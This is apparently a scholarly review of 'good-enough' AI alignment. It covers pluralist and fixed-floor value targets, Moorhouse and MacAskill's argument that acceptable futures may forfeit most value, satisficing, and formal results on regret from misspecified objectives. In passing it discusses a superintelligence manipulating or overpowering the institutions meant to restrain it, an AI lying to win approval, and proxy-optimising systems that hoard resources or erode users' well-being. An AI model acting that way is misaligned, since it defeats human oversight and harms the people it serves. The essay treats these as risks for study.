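In their account, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold societies together. People obey a ruling they dislike because they think the judge had the right to make it, because the state will enforce it, or because they are used to obeying. None of this requires them to change their values. AI systems should similarly fit the setting they work in and follow norms that the local community has helped to shape. They should keep learning as those norms change, and answer to several overlapping authorities instead of one.

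A religious school and a comedy club could then each have an AI that suits them. This is an attractive way to handle the sketch, but communities contain dissenters. A pupil who has secretly lost their faith may be poorly served by the people who decide what the school's AI can discuss. Even a theory that assumes permanent disagreement seems to need a minimum standard. Leibo and colleagues accept some limits on local choice, including widely shared condemnations of extreme acts such as war crimes, which they regard as practical rules and not timeless truths.

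They also assume that an AI's goals will never fit human values exactly. They worry most about any one person, company or AI gaining overwhelming power, and they want strong institutions to prevent it. But institutions can restrain a flawed AI only while it can't overpower or manipulate them, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence could. Leibo and colleagues reply that designers should build decentralised feedback that grows stronger when an AI tries to manipulate it. That would help a great deal, but they don't explain how to build it.

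### A fixed floor

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that representing people's values faithfully would preserve some terrible ones. It cites UNICEF's estimate that about 30 percent of adults believe physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. It also argues that training AI on people's approval teaches it to flatter, because people tend to reward answers that agree with them.

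Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They report that 68 percent of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services, but people can agree with that and still hate bribery.

Kazeev and Phan propose a minimum standard that no local preference can override. The AI's objective is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem. It may do this only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful, and it can't sacrifice any honesty for a better result. If no answer meets all the conditions, it refuses. For example, it could write a persuasive sales pitch but could not invent a customer's testimonial. It also could not exaggerate a drug's benefits, even if this would make a patient more likely to take it and recover. They rule out even helpful exaggeration because an AI judged purely by results would learn that some lies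 are useful.

| What the floor settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| An AI may not tell users a comforting falsehood | How bluntly it puts the truth |
| It may not help with a bribe, even where bribery is normal | Whether economic growth matters more than conservation |
| It may not call a bad plan good because people like it | Which results count as success, such as higher earnings or more autonomy in education |
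| It may not fabricate evidence | Whether career advice puts the family or the individual first |

Most local conventions are open too, although Kazeev and Phan draw the line at imperial units.

The minimum standard does little to settle the case of the blasphemous sketch. A joke isn't a lie, and whether it is legal depends on the country. The standard also permits more than the examples used to justify it suggest. Parents may legally hit their children at home in more than 130 jurisdictions, so requiring lawfulness alone doesn't stop an AI from recommending it. Requiring competence might, given the evidence that hitting children harms them. Kazeev and Phan also mention majority support in several countries for executing people who abandon Islam. An AI could help a legislator in one of those countries draft such a law without saying anything false or doing anything illegal.

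Their test for what belongs above the floor has the same difficulty. They leave a question open if both sides respect the floor and no external benchmark shows that one side is right. They say gender roles have no such benchmark, yet they also want to stop AI from reproducing misogyny. To exclude everything they find appalling, they would probably have to add something like human rights.

### Disputes about the procedure

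Großmann finds a fair process more plausible than a single correct set of values, but he objects that Gabriel and Keeling have only moved the problem, since someone now has to define a fair process. People who disagree about blasphemy, for example, may well also disagree about who should vote on it. Kazeev and Phan worry that, under Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal, negotiations among people with terrible values may end up endorsing those values.

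Moving a disagreement from values to procedures can make it easier to resolve, however. People who will never agree about God often accept the result of the same election. Gabriel wants a procedure that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage, includes everyone willing to cooperate, produces detailed guidance and can cope with widespread moral error, though he doesn't expect to find a perfect one. People could use these standards to compare two imperfect procedures, much as Sen compares imperfect societies.

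Current methods fall well short of them. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, examine crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and "constitutional AI", which trains a model to follow written principles. They argue that none of these gives an AI's answers to controversial moral questions enough justification or political legitimacy. *Justice After Identity* (2026) adds that a model may seem wise only because its training has favoured answers that sound calm and institutional, acknowledge every side and recommend compromise. If asked about the sketch, such a model might give the impression that all reasonable people already agree on an answer.

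### Whose culture and whose law

Leibo and colleagues argue that supposedly neutral principles always bring in assumptions from their designers' culture. Kazeev and Phan grant that their minimum standard comes from a particular tradition, but they say each part of it can be checked against something other than popular opinion. Accuracy can be checked against reality, and competence against results. Honesty can be checked by comparing what an AI tells people with its own estimate of what is true, and lawfulness by looking at whether rules apply predictably to everyone.

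This is a good reply for accuracy. A vaccine either prevents a disease or it doesn't, whatever anyone's culture. Leibo and colleagues resist even this because societies have different standards of evidence. Those differences explain why people disagree about the vaccine, but they don't change whether it works. The reply is weaker for honesty. An external check can establish whether an AI is being honest, but not whether honesty should always outrank kindness. A family might accept every fact about a grandmother's cancer and still think a good doctor would tell her she was getting better.

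Kazeev and Phan also argue that nearly everyone has reason to want a minimum standard, because accuracy, honesty and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal. But swindlers want an AI to be honest with them and not with their victims.

The requirement to be lawful raises the question of whose law applies, since the sketch might be legal where the comedian lives and criminal where somebody reads it. Kazeev and Phan say they mean the rule of law, not obedience to every statute. When a law requires an AI to leave something out, as the European "right to be forgotten" can, they want the AI to interpret the law narrowly and tell users about the omission where that is legal. When a law requires it to say something false, they say it should decline to discuss the subject. If the law forbids silence too, the developer must either obey or leave the country.

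This gives a workable rule for the sketch. Where blasphemy is a crime, the AI declines and says the law is the reason. But comedians in those countries get no help, and a cruel law could pass the test if the state applied it equally to everyone.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) offers a more positive reason to rely on law. Courts use established methods to weigh conflicting values, and the public can write to legislators, comment on proposed regulations and serve on juries. Most current alignment methods give the public no comparable influence. This is a strong argument for following laws that people helped to make, but it doesn't apply to a dictator's decrees.

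### Whether a floor is good enough

A minimum standard is at most part of good-enough alignment, because it limits how an AI behaves, whereas the version of good-enough alignment at issue requires the future to turn out well. An AI could be accurate, honest and lawful by refusing every request. Even if it is also competent, the future will still depend on who uses it. It might, for example, help one company buy most of the world's farmland without breaking any law. Kazeev and Phan's standard also doesn't require an AI to accept correction or shutdown. A superintelligence could find harmful plans that the rules fail to exclude, just as it could with Carlsmith's prohibitions. Fair procedures could add better rules, but even good rules for AI don't guarantee a good future.

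Any target that relies on human judgement should include accuracy and honesty, because if people judge a future by what an AI tells them, their approval is poor evidence that it is good. Honesty isn't strictly necessary, since an AI might bring about a future that people love by lying. The case for lawfulness is less certain because it depends on the laws. People who hid escaped slaves in the nineteenth-century United States were breaking the law, and most people today are glad that they did.

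## The case that a good-enough future forfeits most of what is possible

Suppose AI systems follow fair rules, accept correction and help people build a world that nearly everyone enjoys. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that this world might still have less than half the value of the best one that people could realistically have reached. This could be true even if its inhabitants were right that their lives are wonderful.

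Both authors work at Forethought, a research group that studies how the arrival of very advanced AI might go. They compare a great future to an uninhabited island that an expedition hopes to reach. *No Easy Eutopia* covers the size of the island, which stands for how many of humanity's possible futures would be great if nobody made a serious effort to find the best one. A companion essay covers how well people can steer toward the island.

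### Measuring futures with gambles

Moorhouse and MacAskill define a best feasible future as one that humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of the possibilities. They call a future with at least 90 percent of the value of a best feasible future near-best, or a "eutopia", and one with at least 50 percent mostly great.

These percentages need a unit, which comes from gambles. The best feasible future, $B$, has a value of 1, and extinction, $E$, has a value of 0. Any other future $F$ has the value $p$ at which getting $F$ for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a chance $p$ of $B$ and otherwise $E$:

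$$v(F)=p \quad\text{when}\quad F\sim pB+(1-p)E$$

A future has a value of 0.7 if it is exactly as good as a 70 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 30 percent chance of extinction. A future is less than mostly great if a coin toss between those two outcomes would be better.

Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that the thesis is hard to believe when stated this way. Their short summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, describes a choice between a guaranteed happy, free and peaceful world and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of the best future and a 90 percent chance of extinction in a few hundred years. They grant that moral intuition strongly favours the happy world, but think the intuition is mistaken.

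Some of that intuition may come from a dislike of gambling with humanity's survival. That doesn't affect this measure, because a moral view that is cautious about such gambles gives the safe future a higher value. "Most of what is possible" here means most of the value as measured by these gambles. Anyone who would still refuse the coin toss on reflection already believes that the safe future is mostly great, however many more people or pleasures the best one contains.

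### Flaws that nobody minds

Moorhouse and MacAskill call the happy world in the example common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live on Earth, or beyond it if they choose, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can choose among many cultures and do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little.

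Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a good-enough future, which many people would settle for, could still lose much of its value through mistakes that its inhabitants don't notice or don't mind.

Common-sense utopia might be far too small, for example. If the number of good lives matters, a flourishing galaxy could be billions of times more valuable than a flourishing solar system. Nobody living in the utopia would feel the loss, because extra people in other galaxies wouldn't improve their own lives, and the people who never existed couldn't object.

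Its citizens might also own vast numbers of conscious digital workers who enjoy their work. If owning such a being is wrong, or if switching one off is a death, then this happy society does wrong on an enormous scale. But if digital beings had full rights, they could multiply until they outvoted humans, which would be a disaster on moral views that give human values special importance.

People might also be wrong about what makes a life go well. The main theories of wellbeing mostly agree in practice today, since health and education help people whether wellbeing consists of pleasure, getting what one wants, or things like knowledge and friendship. With advanced technology, the theories would disagree much more. People might choose permanent bliss without knowledge or friends, and be delighted with it. If knowledge and friendship matter in themselves, that future would lose nearly everything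 of value. But if only pleasure matters, a civilisation of artists and explorers who love their lives would waste resources that could have produced far more pleasure.

Often, no available choice leads to a great outcome on most reasonable moral views. For example, some environmentalists might want people to leave most of the universe as a nature reserve. Someone who thinks a planet of flourishing people is better than a barren rock would see that as a waste of nearly everything.

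Moorhouse and MacAskill use history to show that people can overlook flaws this serious. Most societies since the invention of farming have had some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishments, and often even the victims did not see these as wrong. Today people keep tens of billions of farm animals a year in misery, which may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. People with other moral views see different catastrophes in the present, such as more than 70 million abortions a year or the spread of atheism. These views can't all be right, but it would be surprising if ours were the first society to have no grave faults that it overlooks.

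History is good evidence that people can approve of something terrible, but it supports some objections to common-sense utopia better than others. Owning contented digital workers resembles slavery closely enough to be worrying. The objection that the utopia is too small is different, because an empty galaxy has no victims, unlike slavery and factory farming. Someone can believe that slavery ruined ancient Rome and still deny that having too few galaxies would ruin a utopia.

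Moorhouse and MacAskill also suspect a psychological bias. People often think their lives would be almost perfect if they had one more thing, then get it and want something else. We may similarly imagine that a nearly ideal society is just out of reach, when people living in it would see vast room for improvement. This is a reason to distrust our first impression of common-sense utopia, but the later dissatisfaction could be the mistake instead. For example, a person may stop enjoying a good house after a year even though it is still a good house.

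### Multiplying the parts of a good future

A single flaw can do this much damage if a future's value is the product of the values of its parts. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the analogy of a person who has good health, friends and money but suffers from severe depression. That one problem may leave the person's wellbeing closer to that of an average life than to that of the best lives.

In their toy model, the value of the future is the product of $N$ independent factors, which might include happiness, freedom and diversity. Each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5 however many there are, but the expected value of the product, as Forethought's *Better Futures* spells out, is

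$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^N$$

With five factors this is about 0.03. The 75th percentile is only slightly higher, at 0.034, but the 99.9th percentile is about 0.48. If the 99.9th percentile represents the best feasible future, a mostly-great future needs half that score, about 0.24, and only about 1.5 percent of draws reach it. The essay's official definition uses the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64, and about 0.6 percent of draws reach half of that.

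A future can do well on most factors and still fail. For example, six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 and a product of 0.02.

Moorhouse and MacAskill don't say how much the result depends on their assumptions, but it is easy to change them one at a time. The standard in each row of this table is half the value at the 99.9th percentile of that version of the model.

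| Version of the five-factor model | Draws that reach the standard |
|---|---|
| Independent, uniform factors, multiplied | 1.5% |
| All five factors equal to a single uniform draw, multiplied | 13% |
| Each factor the best of ten uniform draws, multiplied | 88% |
| Independent, uniform factors, averaged instead of multiplied | 69% |

The factors are unlikely to be independent, because a society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about population too. But even if all the factors rise and fall together, most futures still don't meet the standard.

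The assumption of uniform draws matters much more. Under it, a society is as likely to get an issue almost completely wrong as almost completely right. If people can try ten ways of handling each issue and recognise the best, nearly nine futures in ten are mostly great. If no factor can fall below 0.9, every future is mostly great, because even five factors of 0.9 multiply to 0.59. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think people may fail to recognise the best way, since the inhabitants of a flawed future may like it as it is.

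The model therefore clearly illustrates how fragile value might be, but the fragility comes from its assumption that the factors multiply. Multiplication is plausible for some factors, since freedom and beauty may be worth nothing in a world where nobody is conscious. It is less plausible for others, since a world of happy, free people who are all very alike seems to have lost something without having lost nearly everything.

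### Fussy and easygoing moral views

Moorhouse and MacAskill also make a more systematic argument, in which they sort moral views by how many futures each view rates as close to the best. Many futures qualify on an *easygoing* view, but so few qualify on a *fussy* view that a mostly-great future has less than, say, a 1 percent chance if humanity survives but tries no harder than today to bring about the best outcome.

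The fussiest views that proponents of this case take seriously are linear, which means that twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. Classical utilitarianism is roughly linear. People could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so on a linear view, a perfect society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

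On a linear view, people must also use those galaxies in almost exactly the right way. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best use of a given amount of matter and energy is probably far better than nearly all the others, much as a few books sell vastly more copies than the rest. In a 2023 survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about the full range of possible experiences, most of which no human has had. But if there is even a fair chance that the best use of resources is vastly better than the rest, that possibility dominates the expected value calculation.

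Linear views imply that a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of common-sense utopia. Many people would take this as a reason to reject linear views and adopt a *bounded* view, on which there is a limit to how good things can get. The essay argues, surprisingly, that most bounded views are fussy too.

The limit might apply to the value of the whole universe. The universe is probably so big that it contains a vast number of alien civilisations, and whatever humanity does will change the total only slightly. A curve is nearly straight over a small enough range, so this view is linear in practice, with each extra galaxy that humanity fills well adding almost as much value as the one before.

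The limit could instead apply to humanity's own contribution, whatever the aliens are doing. If the limit is low enough, common-sense utopia could get more than halfway to it. But now it matters how the view handles bad things. Let $g$ be the amount of good and $b$ the amount of bad, measured so that one star system's worth of either is 1. As an example of a bounded rule, take $f(x)=x/(1+x)$, which rises from 0 towards 1 and gives a single perfect star system a value of 0.5. A view can count goods and bads separately or jointly:

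$$V_{\text{separate}}=f(g)-f(b)\qquad V_{\text{joint}}=f(g-b)$$

A civilisation could spread across all $10^{22}$ stars within reach and make everything wonderful except in one star system, which is as bad as the others are good. On a view that counts goods and bads separately, the goods score almost 1 and the bads score 0.5, so the future is worth about 0.5 and just misses being mostly great. Two bad star systems would lower its value to 0.33. On this view, a future can easily have enough good things, but its value depends heavily on eliminating the bad ones.

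Counted jointly, the same civilisation scores almost 1, which makes this view easygoing. But if a million galaxies of happiness cancel out a million galaxies of equal misery, the value is 0, and adding one perfect star system raises it to 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it hard to believe that such a small change could turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one.

They raise two further objections to views that limit how much value humanity itself can add. Such a view can rank one option above another even when the other offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value in the universe. And if the view sets no limit on how bad things can get, a small risk of a terrible future may outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, so the view may imply that extinction is preferable. They conclude that easygoing views are a narrow and rather implausible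 group.

This argument strongly challenges the claim that common-sense utopia is obviously close to the best possible future, because it is surprisingly hard to write down a rule for valuing futures that supports that claim. But the argument doesn't discuss views on which proportions matter. Someone might judge humanity's future by the share of people who live well, in which case one bad star system in $10^{22}$ hardly matters and neither does the number of galaxies. Philosophers have serious objections to these views too, but every view in the argument, including the linear ones, has some consequence that is hard to accept, so an implausible consequence can't by itself decide between them.

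The argument also assumes that a moral view can compare any two prospects. Eckersley's partial rankings allow for two futures where neither is better and they are not exactly as good as each other. If so, a future may not have a definite percentage of the best one's value. People could still compare the available options, as Sen recommends for societies.

### When people are unsure which view is right

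Someone who gives some weight to both fussy and easygoing views still has to choose between policies, and Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two. A safety-focused policy has a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 percent chance of eutopia and a 5 percent chance of extinction. An upside-focused policy has a 70 percent chance of eutopia, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia.

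They give illustrative values for three kinds of utilitarian view. All three set the best feasible future at 1 and extinction at 0. If eutopia is the best feasible future and dystopia the worst, the policies come out like this:

| View | Common-sense utopia | Worst future | Safety-focused policy | Upside-focused policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Bounded above and below | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.6 |
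| Bounded above only | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999 |

If a person has equal confidence in the three views and averages the rows, the safety-focused policy scores much higher. But averaging this way treats the gap between extinction and the best future as equally important on all three views, which a person need not accept. A second method is to scale the views so that none has higher stakes in general than the others, and the safety-focused policy then scores slightly higher. A third is to find cases where two views seem to agree about how much something matters, and use these to put all the views on one scale. The upside-focused policy then scores far higher.

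Moorhouse and MacAskill lean towards methods that give the unbounded view more influence, although they call such comparisons "very thorny". Their own example gives little support for confidently risking common-sense utopia for something better, because different methods yield different best policies and some are extremely sensitive to a small chance of dystopia.

### Whether people can find a small target

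A mostly-great future might be likely even if very few possible futures are mostly great, provided that people aim for one. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers design them to fly. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the companion essay, considers whether people will aim for a mostly-great future.

One hope is that people, helped by superintelligent advisers, will discover what is best and choose to pursue it. The essay gives a reason to doubt this. People agree today about things like health largely because health is useful for almost any purpose, and they may disagree more once they are rich enough to pursue their ultimate aims. Their aims could diverge like the paths of two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions, who are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred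 miles.

They may also ignore the advice. Suppose you are about to buy your partner a birthday present, but you suspect that after a million years of moral reflection you would give the money to strangers. You would probably still buy the present. Wealth alone doesn't seem to make people much more generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. They give away about $50 billion a year.

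If there is an objective moral truth, it may be so strange that it doesn't motivate people. If there isn't, different people have no reason to end up with exactly the same values, and on a fussy view approximate agreement isn't enough. Even two people who become classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kind of brain or computer produces them most efficiently.

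Trade between groups with different values is a better hope. If most people want common-sense utopia and a small group wants as much happiness in the universe as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the small group all the other galaxies. Both would get a future close to the best by their own standards. People who care about pleasure and people who care about wisdom might also agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. Superintelligent AI could help find and enforce such bargains. The essay considers cases in which as few as one person in a million wants to promote what is truly good.

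Trade works less well between two linear views that each want almost every resource for a different purpose. They are like two believers who agree that worship matters most but disagree about which god to worship. A rich person who wants ever more galaxies as collector's items would also be hard to trade with.

Threats could do more damage. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture a great many of them unless people who do care hand over their resources. On views that count bads separately from goods, or give them much more weight, carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the future's value. The essay also warns that a small group with all the power might include nobody with the right values, and that a majority might ban something that a minority considers supremely valuable.

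MacAskill has revised his estimates in response to these arguments. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it might be. He later raised this to nearly 10 percent, then settled on 5 to 10 percent. The figure is an average over possible futures, not the chance of reaching a great one. It depends on moral and political judgements that nobody can test yet, so it is mainly useful for showing how far these arguments moved someone who had been very pessimistic.

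The possibility of trade weakens the case against a good-enough future. People who are content with common-sense utopia don't need other galaxies, so they would lose almost nothing by letting others use them. A future that most people judge good would forfeit most of its potential only if the majority also stopped everyone else from using what it didn't want. A target that requires only majority approval doesn't rule that out. To do so, it would also have to protect minorities' freedom to pursue what they value, with some limit on the harm they can do.

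### Aiming for a good place to choose from

MacAskill responds to this uncertainty by proposing to postpone the choice. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines a viatopia as a stage at which society is heading for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future will be. Similarly, lost hikers can climb to higher ground and look around before they choose a direction.

He contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians describe an ideal society and try to build it, but later generations have usually found their ideals appalling. "Protopians" solve the most urgent problems one by one. MacAskill likes their modesty but thinks their approach gives too little guidance when superintelligent AI creates many huge problems at once. For example, it doesn't settle whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser first.

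Wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war would help a society whatever it decided to aim for. MacAskill adds conditions that would help it choose well. People should be able and willing to reflect on their values, good arguments should tend to win, and many different futures should remain possible. One form a viatopia might take is the "long reflection" that he and the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier proposed, in which humanity makes itself safe and then takes its time to work out what a good future would be.

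Common-sense utopia could be a viatopia if its inhabitants kept thinking about their values and left the use of other galaxies undecided. On a fussy view, the same society would be a much worse prospect if it fixed its values permanently. This lock-in, more than any imperfection, would make a pleasant future fall far short of what is possible.

The proposal requires much less of AI than perfect alignment does. An AI could help people stay safe, bargain and reason well without knowing what the best future is. But MacAskill's list is provisional, and parts of it are in tension. He wants to keep options open, and also wants the institutions that do this to be hard to overturn. People would have to decide which options to close, and these would include torturing digital minds in a distant galaxy.

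A reader of the summary who works on alignment doubted that questions about the best future should change what anyone does now. The reader thought people should work out how to align AI and make sure that whoever controls it has good intentions, and that a long reflection would probably follow. The reply from Forethought's side was that the questions matter, but that it is still unclear how much anyone can do about them. The reader has a point about doing the alignment work first, since a catastrophe would prevent a long reflection. But good intentions leave much of the difficulty unresolved, because a well-meaning ruler who was sure of the right values might see no need to reflect.

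### Whether it is rational to settle

Some philosophers and economists think there is nothing wrong with stopping at a good option. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, called this "satisficing" in 1956. He and James March later gave the example of searching a haystack for a needle sharp enough to sew with, which is much quicker than searching for the sharpest needle in it. Simon argued that people and organisations satisfice because they have limited time, knowledge and brainpower.

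In 1984 the philosopher Michael Slote made the bolder claim that it can be reasonable to take less than the best even when a better option is available and has no added drawback. If a fairy grants a man one wish and he asks to be comfortably off for the rest of his life, Slote doesn't think he is irrational for not asking for more. Philip Pettit replied in the same symposium. He accepted satisficing as a way to save effort, but he thought it irrational to choose an option while recognising that another is better, because the person has a reason to take the better one and no reason to take the worse.

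Slote also applied the idea to morality, in a theory called satisficing consequentialism, which says that an act is permissible if its results are good enough. Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, sets out several versions and argues that all of them permit people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose a future needs a value of 0.5 to be good enough and the world is heading for 0.9. If an official presses a button that lowers it to 0.5 for no reason, a simple threshold permits the act because the result is still good enough. Bradley argues that adding a rule about how much people must sacrifice doesn't help. Later defenders have tried letting people limit their effort while requiring them to do as much good as that effort allows.

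Bradley's objection defeats a threshold that treats all acceptable futures as equally worth choosing, but supporters of good-enough alignment don't need that kind of threshold. They can say that all futures above the threshold are acceptable but some are better than others, and that nobody should give up a better one without a reason. They can then defend stopping at a good future on Simon's grounds, because looking for a better one takes effort and may be dangerous.

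The better the safe option is, the more strongly risk counts in favor of stopping there. If common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, it would be foolish to stake it on a 50 percent chance of the best future with extinction otherwise. If it is worth 0.0001, as on the unbounded view in the table, the same gamble looks very attractive. So the risk gives people with easygoing views good reason to be cautious, but it doesn't refute a fussy view on that view's own terms.

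But people rarely have to gamble immediately. A society that has reached common-sense utopia could spend ten thousand years studying its options and lose very little, even on most fussy views. Risk and the effort of searching are therefore much better reasons to pause at that point than to stay there forever.

### Bostrom's rule and Soares's scale

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that people who want to help humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Under this rule, any such outcome is good enough, even if a better one was possible. Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, not a principle that always holds.

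Bostrom's definition of an existential disaster includes anything that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential, even if everybody survives. A common-sense utopia might therefore count as a disaster if it could never change or expand, but it would not if it kept its options open.

The rule works well if okay futures are all about equally valuable, or if people can't do much to influence which one they get. Moorhouse and MacAskill deny that okay futures are equally valuable. If humanity has an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster, and the futures in which it does have an average value of 0.1, the expected value of the future is about 0.08. Removing every risk of disaster would raise this to 0.1, but doubling the average value of the okay futures would raise it to 0.16. That is a good argument for some work on better futures, but it doesn't show that such work should come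 first, because people know far more about how to prevent a pandemic or an AI takeover than about how to double the value of the distant future.

Nate Soares sets even higher standards in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022), which sorts outcomes into grades. A "strong utopia" achieves at least 95 percent of the future's potential value. A "weak utopia" loses more than 5 percent but is at least as good as filling our part of the universe with glorious human civilisations in which nothing goes badly wrong. A "pretty good" outcome is worse than that, but at least as good as filling the same space with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022. A "meh" outcome is worse again, but no worse than an empty universe. The lowest two grades are dystopias.

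Soares doesn't define value for his scale, so readers have to apply their own standard. If population size matters a great deal, common-sense utopia doesn't reach "pretty good", because a hundred billion blissful people are very few compared with a universe full of fairly happy ones. It would be a "meh" outcome, in the same broad band as a universe of paperclips, although Soares puts outcomes with a lot of conscious experience in a separate grade. Most people would find it absurd to call the happiest society in history "meh". Someone with a linear view can accept that it is wonderful for everyone who lives there and still think that people gave up nearly all the good they could have done by leaving other galaxies empty.

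## How strongly an imperfect objective can be pursued before it does harm

Much of the argument about fragility depends on whether an AI's errors are small, yet few participants say how to measure an error. Several researchers have tried to measure errors mathematically, but they reach very different conclusions, mostly because they measure different things.

### Errors that are small everywhere

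As before, let $f$ be the human value function and $g$ the AI's. Suppose the two never differ by more than some amount $\varepsilon$:

$$|f(x)-g(x)|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every state }x$$

Let $x_f$ be the state that people value most and $x_g$ the state that the AI values most. Then

$$f(x_g)\;\ge\; g(x_g)-\varepsilon\;\ge\; g(x_f)-\varepsilon\;\ge\; f(x_f)-2\varepsilon$$

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because the AI rates $x_g$ highest. The regret is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$, however powerful the AI becomes. If values run from 0 to 1 and the AI is never wrong by more than 0.05, the resulting world's value is within 0.1 of the best possible.

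This refutes the strictest version of fragility, on which any error ruins the future. The proof also works under a weaker assumption. The AI must not overrate any state, or underrate the best state, by more than $\varepsilon$, but it can underrate the other states by any amount. An AI that underrated nearly every good future would therefore still be safe if it recognised one of them and never mistook a bad future for a good one.

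The guarantee is hard to rely on because it depends on the AI's largest error in any state. In the railway example, the AI that swaps the two middle values is wrong by 0.3 about two of the four states, so the guarantee allows it to lose up to 0.6, though in fact it loses nothing. The AI that gives the crash a value of 1 is wrong about only one state, but that error is as large as possible, so the guarantee puts no useful limit on the loss. The number of errors and their average size are therefore poor guides to safety, because an AI that optimises hard will choose whichever state it rates highest, even if that rating is wrong. Nobody can check every state of a large system either. A rail yard with 40 switches has over a trillion settings, compared with four for a junction with two switches.

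Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, turn a limit on regret into a definition of approximate alignment. A policy $\pi$ is $\varepsilon$-value aligned with a person whose reward function is $R$ if

$$V_R^*(s)-V_R^{\pi}(s)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every state }s$$

Here $s$ is the situation in which the robot starts, $V_R^{\pi}(s)$ is the total reward it can expect to collect for the person from there, and $V_R^*(s)$ is the most that any policy could collect. Exact alignment means $\varepsilon=0$. This gives "good enough" a definite meaning, at least for one person with a known reward function. The definition depends only on what a robot achieves, so a robot with a different reward function is exactly aligned if every policy that is best by its own rewards is also best by the person's.

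Whether an error in an objective is small depends on how much the best possible policy can earn. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a proxy that is correct except that it gives a little reward for reaching a means to the goal. The AI then keeps pursuing the means and never pursues the goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI runs a laboratory looking for cures. A cure is worth 100, and a day of research has a 1 percent chance of finding one, so research earns 1 a day on average. If the proxy also gives 5 points for each day the laboratory keeps its money in the bank, the AI will hoard money forever. The error of 5 is five times the daily average that the best possible policy can earn, even though it is only a twentieth of the value of a cure.

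Brown and colleagues want a short "driver's test" that would tell an aligned robot from a misaligned one. They prove that such a test can establish exact alignment if the robot is rational, if its rewards are a weighted sum of features that the tester knows, and if the tester can ask about its rewards or its preferences between courses of action. A tester who can only ask which action the robot would take can't establish exact alignment. These results are encouraging for simple robots, but the proof assumes that the tester knows which features the robot's values depend on and that the robot answers honestly, and people doubt both assumptions for a superintelligence.

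### Leaving out something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a more specific error, in which designers give a robot a proxy that leaves out some of what people value. In the model, the state of the world consists of $L$ attributes, and people's utility $U$ rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state $s$ is possible only if $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ also rises with each attribute. The proxy includes only some of the attributes, and the robot increases it as far as it can.

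Their example is a system that recommends online content. People care about advertising revenue ($A$), the quality of engagement ($B$), the diversity of content ($C$) and the well-being of the community ($D$). The true value is $A+B+C+D$, and limited space and attention mean that

$$A^2+B^2+C^2+D^2\le 100$$

Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers tell the system to maximise $A+B$. Assume that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the service starts with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue:

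| $A$ and $B$ (each) | $C$ and $D$ (each) | Proxy, $A+B$ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy works well. Raising $A$ from 1 to 2 uses only 3 units of the budget, while lowering $C$ from 7 to 6 frees 13. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing a proxy made of the attributes that matter most at the margin will improve the true value for a while, provided the system doesn't waste resources. Here the improvement ends when all four attributes reach 5, and the designers should then stop the system or change its objective. If they don't, the trade gets steadily worse. In the last step of the table, the system gives up 2 units of diversity and well-being to gain 0.14 units of revenue and engagement.

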